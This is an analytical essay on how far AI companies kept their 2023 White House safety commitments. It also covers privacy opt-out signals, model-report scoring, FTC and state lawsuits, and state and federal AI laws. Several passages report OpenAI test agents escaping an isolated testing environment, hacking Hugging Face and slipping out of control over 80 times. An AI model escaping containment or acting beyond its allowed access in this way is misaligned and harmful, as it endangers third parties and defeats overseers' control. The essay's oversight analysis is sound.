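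California already had a weaker law covering Do Not Track, the older signal that the working group was debating. Since January 2014, the state has required websites that track people to disclose how they respond to the signal, but does not require them to honor it. A site can comply by stating in its privacy policy that it does not respond, and many do.

In August 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million, the first public penalty under the newer law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that Sephora had told customers it did not sell their data while letting outside companies track them in exchange for advertising and analytics services, which counted as a sale. When his investigators turned on Global Privacy Control, those companies still received the data. Sephora did not fix the problems within the 30 days it was given. The state did not have to show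 that Sephora had broken a promise about the signal, and unlike the FTC under Section 5, it could seek a penalty for a first violation.

Enforcement has grown since, but some large companies were still not obeying California's rule five years after it took effect. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million over allegations that included sharing readers' data with advertisers after the readers had opted out. That September California's privacy agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly for failing to honour signals such as Global Privacy Control, in a case that began with one customer's complaint. The same month, California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint search for businesses that ignored the signal.

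Every major browser had offered the Do Not Track signal, but websites ignored it. Websites had to obey Global Privacy Control, but Chrome, Safari and Edge did not offer it as a built-in setting, so most people needed to install an extension or switch browsers to use it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to address this in 2024, objecting to its requirements for mobile operating systems. In October 2025 he signed a narrower bill, the Opt Me Out Act, which from January 2027 requires browsers to include an easily found setting for an opt-out signal.

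The legal duty is the clearest difference between the two signals, but Global Privacy Control also restricts companies less. In California it stops a business from selling data or sharing it for behavioral advertising, but the business can still collect data for its own use. Privacy groups would have rejected that meaning in 2013. By 2020 many companies had also bought software to manage consent under European privacy law, which made another opt-out cheaper to add, and some browsers had already restricted the third-party cookies that advertisers were defending in 2013. A voluntary signal with the same narrow meaning might therefore have done better in 2020 than Do Not Track did, though a company could still have stopped honouring it if doing so lost money.

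## How far AI companies kept the 2023 commitments

The 2023 AI commitments had no official monitor, so journalists and academics checked whether companies kept them. In July 2024, a year after the commitments were made, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each promise, and all but Inflection replied. The Benton Institute's summary, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), said the companies were doing more red-teaming and adding more watermarks, but it was unclear what the commitments themselves had changed. Heikkilä found less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publishing model reports. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence "patchy".

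Heikkilä relied largely on short answers from the companies. A year later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on what they had published.

### From a promise to a score

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the White House text. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, which made 480 scores. They used only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, research papers, model reports and product policies, and ignored leaks and news coverage. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship model rather than working out which models the scope clause covered.

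One indicator is based on the promise that model reports will include "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". A company had to publish the results of such tests to earn the point. Amazon's report on its Nova models described red-teaming by people and by software, inside and outside the company, but gave no results, so Amazon scored 0. Anthropic published red-teaming results for Claude 3.5 and scored 1. Only five of the 16 companies earned this point.

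Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed the other 117. Wang and colleagues call the 75.6% rate "substantial agreement", which is generous, since it is roughly midway between perfect agreement and the 50% expected from two people answering yes-or-no questions at random. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

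### The results

The mean score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

| Group | Companies | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
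| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Non-members | 10 | 40.7% |

The two comparisons in this table divide the companies in nearly the same way. By the end of 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's members were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, all of which signed in July. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average, so signing early does not seem to explain much on its own.

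Wang and colleagues counted membership of the forum as a way of sharing information about risks, so it earned companies up to two of the 30 points. Two points equal 6.7 percentage points, a fifth of the gap between members and non-members. The rest of the gap may reflect the kind of company that joins. Members had to develop frontier models, and a company that does so has more occasion to publish safety tests than one that mainly sells business software.

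The averages for each commitment differ even more:

| Commitment | Mean score | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| 2. Sharing information about risks | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| 3. Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | 0 or 1 | 11 or 10 |
| 4. Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| 5. Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 14 | 1 |
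| 6. Model reports | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| 8. Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 | 5 |

The third row has two sets of numbers because Wang and colleagues give two means for model-weight security, 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their discussion of the results. They also write that eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. If so, the other five could each have met at most two of the three indicators, and the mean could be no higher than 5 × 66.7% ÷ 16 = 20.8%, which is below the 22.9% in the discussion.

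The company-by-company tables explain why the mean score for protecting weights appears as both 22.9% and 16.7%. The higher figure includes all three points for Palantir, which the tables give it by default because, as far as the researchers know, it does not develop frontier models. The lower figure leaves those points out. The same three points explain why Palantir's total is 46.7% in one place and 36.7% in another. Scale AI's total is given as both 40% and 36.7% because one table credits it with sharing safety information with other companies and another does not.

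The published averages use the higher totals. With the lower totals, the September signatories' mean would fall from 44.6% to 42.9%, and the overall mean from 53.3% to 52.5%. Adobe's 36.7% agrees with its detailed table, so it does not explain the mismatch. These errors barely affect the main results, but the 17% figure depends on how one company is treated.

### Points for doing nothing

The 92% score for watermarking overstates compliance even more. Only eight of the companies developed models that produced images or audio. The others received all four points for marking content that their models couldn't make. Amazon also received the audio point, although its flagship model produced images but no audio.

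The score for marking AI-generated content is somewhat informative, because the eight companies with models that generate audio or visual content averaged about 84%, the highest average for any commitment. Six of the eight sat on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body that sets a standard for recording where a file came from. Apple, the only company to score zero, had image models but no published way of marking their output.

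Leaving out the watermarking commitment lowers the overall mean from 53% to 47%. The effect on some companies is greater. Palantir got seven of its 14 points by default, four for watermarking and three for model weights. It earned the other seven on the 23 indicators that applied to it, a score of 30%.

The published score of 34% for the fourth commitment, by contrast, understates how well the companies kept it. They promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report flaws, *or* to include AI systems in their existing bounty programmes. Wang and colleagues treated these options as two separate indicators, so a company that chose one scored 50% for a promise it had kept in full. Eight companies, half the signatories, did at least one of the two and so kept the promise as literally worded.

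Scoring was also strict where the promise was specific. Adobe red-teamed its image generator but received no credit because it did not publish which dangers it had looked for. Scale AI tested other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, but received no credit for internal red-teaming because it had not described such tests on its own models. The researchers were lenient on the vaguest promises. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

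### What a low score means

In this study, a company that kept a promise but published nothing about it scored the same as a company that ignored the promise. But only the sixth commitment required companies to report to the public. The other seven account for 23 of the 30 indicators, and on most of these a company could have done everything it promised without publishing anything.

On model-weight security, only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats to its models. Describing defences in detail may help attackers, so a company could have scored zero because it was careless or because it chose not to disclose its defences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company had published something on each of the three indicators.

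The fairest test is therefore the sixth commitment, where publishing was itself the promise. The mean there was 64%, and the breakdown is more revealing than the mean:

| What the company published about its flagship model | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| What it can do | 16 |
| What people should not use it for | 15 |
| What people should use it for | 12 |
| Its limitations | 12 |
| Its effects on societal risks such as bias | 7 |
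| Safety evaluations for severe dangers | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

Every company published its model's abilities, which it would want to advertise anyway, but fewer than a third published the two items that could most embarrass them. Only Anthropic earned all seven points. In terms of the earlier inequality, companies kept the parts of the promise for which *c* was close to zero or negative.

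The scores don't measure the pledge's effect, because Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, at a single date. Salesforce, for example, earned a point for protecting children through its role in a task force against child abuse material, based on a document from 2019, four years before the company signed. Measuring the effect would require comparing companies' behaviour before and after signing, ideally alongside similar companies that never signed.

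Researchers who scored companies on the commitments suggest, as a partial remedy, that companies could publish a report six months after making a pledge, listing what they did for each promise and whether each action was new. Anthropic already keeps a web page that matches its actions to its commitments. The researchers rejected some claims that other companies published. Meta, for instance, counted its public model documentation as sharing information about risks, but the study gave credit only for sharing information that was not already public.

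### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late model report

On 25 March 2025, three months after the study's cut-off date, Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro free of charge without publishing a model report. Google claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta had released model reports, and that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety".

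Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. On 3 April, its head of product for Gemini first explained to TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", according to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the company's conduct. On 9 April, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that the omission broke the 2023 pledge. Google published a six-page model card a week later, 22 days after the release.

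The dispute over whether Google had kept its commitments continued after it published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* quoted an AI governance expert who found the safety information "meager". Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the models became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon".

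Whether Google broke its promise depends on wording that the White House left vague. The companies had agreed to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases" within scope. Gemini 2.5 Pro was new and, by Google's account, ahead of its rivals, so it fell within the July scope clause on either reading. Anyone could use it free of charge, so it is hard to argue that it was not a public release, and the pledge makes no exception for experiments. If calling a model "experimental" were enough to exempt it, a company could avoid the promise for as long as it kept the label.

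Google's better defence is that the pledge sets no deadline for the report, and Google did publish one. But a report is most useful while people are deciding whether to trust a model. A company that published a thorough report ten months after release, when most users had moved to the next model, would arguably have kept the wording of the promise, but its users would have gained almost nothing from the report. Google's delay was much shorter, at 22 days, though its first document was also much thinner than the one it promised for later.

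In August 2025 British lawmakers took up the complaint, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It added that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, some of them by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. Those checks fall under the first commitment, on testing, and don't answer a complaint about publishing, which falls under the sixth.

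Google published the model card a week after Fortune's first article, so bad publicity may have sped up the release. But Google had already planned to publish something eventually, and the articles may have affected only the date.

### A test that caused harm

A more serious failure in July 2026 exposed a gap in the first commitment. Wang and colleagues had given OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, but its agents escaped from a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. California's attorney general later alleged that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days.

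The 2023 text calls for companies to examine whether their models could help with cyberattacks, but it doesn't specify how secure those tests must be. OpenAI could therefore have kept the first commitment to the letter while its tests put other companies at risk. The testing promises focus on "major public releases", on the assumption that the danger begins when a model is released. A score based on whether a company tests, and for what, would not have revealed the weakness either.

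### Whether the FTC could punish a late report

The Gemini case is a useful test of the FTC's authority over deceptive practices, because the promise to publish model reports is the easiest of the eight commitments to check. The FTC would have to show that a representation was both misleading and material.

The representation is the easiest part, because Google publicly agreed to the commitments, much as it had claimed to follow the industry code in the Safari case.

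The FTC would find it harder to show that the promise misled anyone. It would need to establish that reasonable people expected a report on the day of release, although the text sets no date. The word "significant", the loose scope clause and the statement that companies only "intend" the commitments to last would also weaken its case. If the text had required companies to publish their adversarial test results on the day they released a model, the FTC could have proved a breach by comparing the release and publication dates.

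Materiality may be an even greater obstacle. Someone choosing a free chatbot for homework help probably doesn't look for its model report first, and would choose the same chatbot if there were no report. The case for materiality is stronger when a hospital pays for a model and relies on the developer's safety tests, but the FTC would need evidence that such customers exist and knew about the promise. The White House announced the pledges to reassure the general public, which makes them hard to connect to any particular purchase.

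A company's later statements could be easier for the FTC to challenge than the pledge itself. In August 2025, Google DeepMind told Fortune that it was fulfilling its commitments. That was a claim about the present, so it was true or false regardless of what the company had intended in 2023. The FTC would still struggle to challenge it, because the April model card was already public and the pledge was vague enough to make the claim defensible. The FTC would have a much stronger case against a company that claimed to be keeping its promises while secretly skipping its safety tests.

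Even a successful case would probably not lead to a fine, since the company must usually have broken an earlier FTC order. The order Google broke in the Safari case concerned privacy, so a late safety report would be unlikely to violate it.

### The federal inquiry of 2026

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official told ABC News that the agency was examining alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

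The FTC's power over "unfair" practices may matter more than its power over "deceptive" ones. If a company's agents break into someone else's computers, the FTC could try to argue that the company was reckless, even if it can't point to a statement the company contradicted.

In mid-October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. It asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and content about privacy policies, and it reportedly plans to seek testimony from top executives. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is comparing what the companies told customers with what they did.

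The FTC has not announced that the 2023 commitments are among the statements it is examining. It declined to give details when it confirmed the inquiry, and Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations or what enforcement might follow.

### The states go to court

State attorneys general have moved faster, under their own laws against deceptive business practices. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Alabama opened a deceptive-practices investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, 2026). On 14 October eight more states filed separate lawsuits, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. Texas has brought a similar case.

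None of these cases appears to rest on the eight White House promises. The states have mostly relied on statements that OpenAI made to its own customers. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission" and cites messages assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. Such a message may lead a parent to let a child use the product, so its materiality is much easier to argue than that of a model report.

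In 2023 OpenAI voluntarily pledged to devote 20% of its computing power over four years to "superalignment", research on controlling AI that becomes smarter than people. Florida alleges in its lawsuit that the superalignment team received only 1–2%, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

Like the seventh White House commitment, this pledge concerned safety research, but it contained a number. A court could compare 2% with 20% much more easily than it could decide whether a company had "prioritised" research on societal risks. Florida would still have to address the four-year period, which had not ended when OpenAI dissolved the team, and whether ordinary users cared how OpenAI allocated its computing power.

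The lawsuit that eight states filed in October relates more closely to the first commitment. The states allege that OpenAI misled users into believing ChatGPT had undergone adequate safety testing, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing until OpenAI adds safeguards. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. In reply to Texas, it said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry and "not just one company", according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*.

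California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November 2026, deals most directly with how OpenAI develops and tests its models. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had earlier brought the Sephora case over Global Privacy Control, alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. He said the company's flawed testing environment made the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, a claim that doesn't depend on any promise.

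California is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The total depends on how a court counts violations. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be at most $200,000 per defendant, which is negligible for a company valued by investors at more than $850 billion. If it counted a violation for every Californian who read a misleading statement, the total could be thousands of times larger. The state is also asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

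OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit singled out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident.

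## What became of the 2023 commitments after January 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which Biden had signed less than fifteen months earlier. The revocation removed the basis for the order's reporting duty for AI developers, which overlapped with three of the eight commitments. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), Trump soon signed another order that directed agencies to promote AI "free from ideological bias" but did not mention discrimination by AI systems, a subject of the seventh commitment.

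The commitments outlasted the order because the companies had made them and the president could not revoke them. Trump's administration did not formally withdraw the government's endorsement, and the July 2023 text is still online in an archived copy of Biden's White House website. But no official tracks which of the 16 companies still follow the commitments, so the companies' own statements are the best guide to whether they do.

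### What the companies say now

In March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, reported that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its website. They had appeared on a page once called "Tracking Voluntary Commitments", which Anthropic had set up to show how it was meeting its commitments. A separate pledge against AI-generated sexual images remained. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had not changed its position and was fixing the page. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," he said.

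By 28 August, Anthropic was again listing the White House commitments. The removal therefore looks more like an editing mistake than a renunciation, though Anthropic restored them only after an outside group noticed they were missing.

The restored entry gave the 2023 commitments little prominence. It linked Anthropic's testing, security and model reports to newer pledges, mainly a G7 code of conduct and commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul. Other signatories also cite the Seoul commitments. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) traces its origin to them, and Google DeepMind named them when it answered British lawmakers in August 2025.

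People of Color in Tech reported that several technology companies had confirmed after Trump's election that their AI commitments had not changed. Such statements are easy to make, because nobody monitors the 2023 commitments and a company can stop following them without announcing it. Formally renouncing them would only attract press coverage like that Anthropic received for editing a webpage.

### The Seoul commitments

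Sixteen AI companies, including nine that had signed the White House pledge, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 at the Seoul summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. The Seoul text lists all eight White House promises, in nearly the same words, as existing best practices. A company that keeps its Seoul commitments would therefore also keep most of its 2023 commitments, even if it never mentions the White House pledge.

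The important addition was a promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A framework sets thresholds beyond which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards. For instance, a company might set a threshold at the ability to guide a biology graduate through making a pathogen, and test each new model for that ability. If a model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on answers and tighter security for the weights, and checks whether they are strong enough. The company promises not to develop or deploy the model if no safeguards are strong enough.

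This filled the gap that Ee and O'Brien noticed in 2023, when companies promised to test for dangers but not to hold back a model that failed. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has met them, so a company that never wants to hold back a model can set them high.

In outline, Microsoft watches for early signs of high-risk abilities, investigates further if it finds them, and adds safeguards before deciding on deployment. Its framework sets thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The White House's 2023 list of dangers to test for included bias, for which the framework has no threshold, but not manipulation.

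### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. In it, Anthropic promised to stop training and deployment if a model's abilities exceeded the company's safeguards, and not to resume until the safeguards caught up. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a rewritten policy without that promise, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026). The new policy relies on a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and lets the company decide whether to continue. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

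The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone falls behind other developers and barely reduces the overall risk. If one of five companies building equally dangerous models pauses, at least four-fifths of the danger remains, and probably more, because its customers and researchers may move to the other four. If the paused company was also the most careful, the industry's average safety standard also falls.

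Critics, including the Center for AI Safety in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, object that loosening commitments creates a vicious cycle. Looser commitments speed up AI development, and the faster race gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments again. In the example, the other four companies now know that the fifth won't stop either, so each has less reason to slow down.

The cycle is plausible, but it depends on competitors taking Anthropic's policy into account, and they may have been racing just as hard while the promise was in force. The condition Semafor reported is a more concrete weakness. A company with a year's lead can stop for three months and still be ahead, so it loses relatively little by pausing. It would lose far more in a close race, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners on safety. The revised promise therefore applies when it is easiest to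 keep. On the other hand, a promise to pause regardless of competitors would have been worth little if Anthropic had come to believe it would lose too much by keeping it.

In 2023 Anthropic was unlikely to have to pause, so its promise to do so cost it almost nothing. Keeping the promise became more expensive as models grew more capable and the company had more revenue to lose. Do Not Track failed partly for a similar reason, because honouring the signal began to cost advertisers more.

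The rewrite did not break the White House commitments, since none of the eight mentions a pause. It is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic still cited the Seoul commitments in July 2026, and it could argue that the rewrite is compatible with them because they let each company set its own thresholds.

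Anthropic also made new promises about disclosure. Every three to six months, it now publishes reports on the risks of its systems and whether it should continue developing them. Independent outsiders can review them. The public may learn more about a dangerous model than under the old policy, but Anthropic has promised less about how it will handle such a model.

### The promises that became law

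Several of the 2023 promises now have some legal force, mostly through state laws. The main ones are California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025) and New York's RAISE Act. Another California law, SB 942, covers the labelling of AI-generated content, and the European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models there.

| Law | Who must comply | Start date | Maximum penalty |
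|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties limited to those with revenue above $500 million a year | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| California SB 942 | Providers of generative AI systems with more than 1 million monthly users | August 2026 | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
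| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Suppliers of such models in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, or about 53 minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. The European maximum for the same company would be $300 million, or about eleven days' revenue.

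SB 315, a 2026 Illinois law, will require outside safety audits from 2028. In October 2026 California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The law firm attributes the wave of state legislation partly to more powerful models and recent cyber breaches by AI agents. These laws address one of the main weaknesses of the 2023 commitments, which did not require anyone to audit compliance.

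No single law covers all eight commitments, and some commitments have no counterpart in any of these laws:

| Commitment | Closest legal duty | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | The EU requires adversarial testing of the most capable models. California and New York require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. | In the United States, the choice of tests, and any testing for bias |
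| 2. Sharing information about risks | California, New York and the EU require reports of serious incidents to the authorities. | Sharing information with other companies |
| 3. Protecting model weights | California requires the safety plan to cover the security of unreleased weights. The EU requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. | In California, the level of security |
| 4. Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | None | The whole promise |
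| 5. Marking AI-generated audio and images | California requires hidden marks in images, video and audio, and a free detection tool. | Marking by smaller providers |
| 6. Model reports | California requires a public report by the time of release. | Discussion of bias, and full test results |
| 7. Research on societal risks | None | The whole promise |
| 8. Addressing society's greatest challenges | None | The whole promise |

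The fifth commitment, on watermarking, has the closest match in law. California's SB 942 covers the same kinds of content and also requires a detection tool, but it removes much of the flexibility in the 2023 wording. A company that never finished its watermark could owe a new penalty every day. The EU's marking rule goes further by covering text as well.

Anthropic's website reflects this change. In August 2025 the company said that watermarks were mostly for images, which its models did not produce, and that it was following technical developments. By July 2026 it said it was preparing to comply with "applicable laws by the relevant legal deadlines". Its Claude models can speak, but the 2023 promise exempted the default voices of AI assistants, so Anthropic had little to mark under that promise.

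SB 53 also sets a deadline, which the sixth commitment lacked. A developer must publish its report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. Google's 22-day delay in publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have broken this rule had the law been in force and the model been large enough. SB 53 exempts models that a company shares mainly to develop or evaluate them, but a free public release would hardly fit that exemption, even if labeled "experimental".

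In one respect, SB 53 requires companies to report less than the 2023 commitments did. The law concerns catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 50 people, so a report can satisfy it without discussing bias. When Wang and colleagues checked, most signatories' reports already left out societal risks such as bias, and SB 53 gives those companies no reason to add them.

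For the first and third commitments, SB 53 requires a large developer to write and publish its own safety plan and then follow it. If the developer materially changes the plan, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. This requirement resembles the FTC's authority over deceptive practices, but California doesn't have to prove that the promise mattered to customers.

Companies can limit this exposure by choosing which promises go into the plan. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and similar laws, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. California can seek a penalty if Anthropic breaks the framework, but Anthropic can rewrite the scaling policy, as it did in February 2026, without the same risk. Keeping two documents is reasonable, because a company might promise less if it had to be willing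 to defend every promise in court. But readers need to know which document a promise comes from to tell whether the state can enforce it.

The seventh and eighth commitments probably have no counterpart in these laws because they are too vague. A legislature would struggle to define how much research on societal risks is enough, or what counts as helping to solve society's greatest challenges. The laws also omit the fourth commitment, although it is specific enough that anyone can check whether a company runs a bounty programme. SB 53 instead protects employees who report dangers. Employees may know about problems that no outsider could find, but an outside researcher who discovers a flaw still depends on the company's goodwill for a reward.

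### Federal attempts to override the states

These state laws may not last in their present form, because the Trump administration has spent much of its second term trying to override state AI laws. The Senate blocked the most direct attempt on 1 July 2025 by voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

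Trump then turned to executive action, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement arguing that federal regulation could implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency had no such power. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. An executive order can start lawsuits and withhold grants, but only Congress or a court can displace a state law.

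The administration has had more influence on states that were still deciding. A Utah bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as California's SB 53 does. A state House committee passed it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", and the bill died in that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote and plans to bring the bill back. In May Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based on notices, before any court had ruled on challenges to the original act by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

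On 23 July 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill, drawn from the broader proposed Great American AI Act, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. The bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 53. It would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

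Those areas cover most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 do. The word "new" could protect duties already in force, but companies would probably dispute whether it protects duties that begin later, such as the Illinois audits. California's labelling law seems safer because it concerns none of the three areas.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which changed the bill's prospects. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. For example, if the federal act allowed 72 hours to report an incident, a state could still require a report within 24 hours but could not allow 15 days. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without him. The new version would also add disclosure and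 audit requirements for AI systems that help build other AI systems, which the 2023 commitments did not mention.

On 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress for a framework that preserves state authority over consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Under its proposal, the federal government would handle risks of national and international scope. Congress would therefore be responsible for most subjects of the 2023 commitments, including red-teaming for weapons risks and the security of model weights.

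Technology companies reasonably complain about having to comply with many different laws. Their trade group, the CCIA, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2 December). His argument is stronger for rules on everyday AI products than for SB 53, which applies most of its duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. At the time of the panel debate, Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law.

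### Whether the promises have expired

The companies intended their commitments to last until regulations covered "substantially the same issues". A company that wanted to stop following them could now cite SB 53 or the EU's AI Act, much as the data brokers of the Individual Reference Services Group cited a financial privacy law when they disbanded in 2001.

The clause gives this argument some support because it does not specify federal rules. A Californian law also has effects well beyond California, since anyone can read a safety report once a developer publishes it on its website. A second report under the White House pledge might therefore add nothing. European law is less of a substitute because it requires companies to give detailed technical documents to regulators and business customers but not to the general public, and companies promised public reports under the sixth commitment.

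There are better reasons to think that the commitments have not expired. Apple signed them nine months after Executive Order 14110, which also overlapped with them, so neither Apple nor the government treated a partial overlap as the end of the pledge. The context also favours the reading that only a national law would end the commitments. In its introduction to the July 2023 text, the White House promised to pursue bipartisan legislation, and nothing in it suggests that officials expected a single state's law to be enough.

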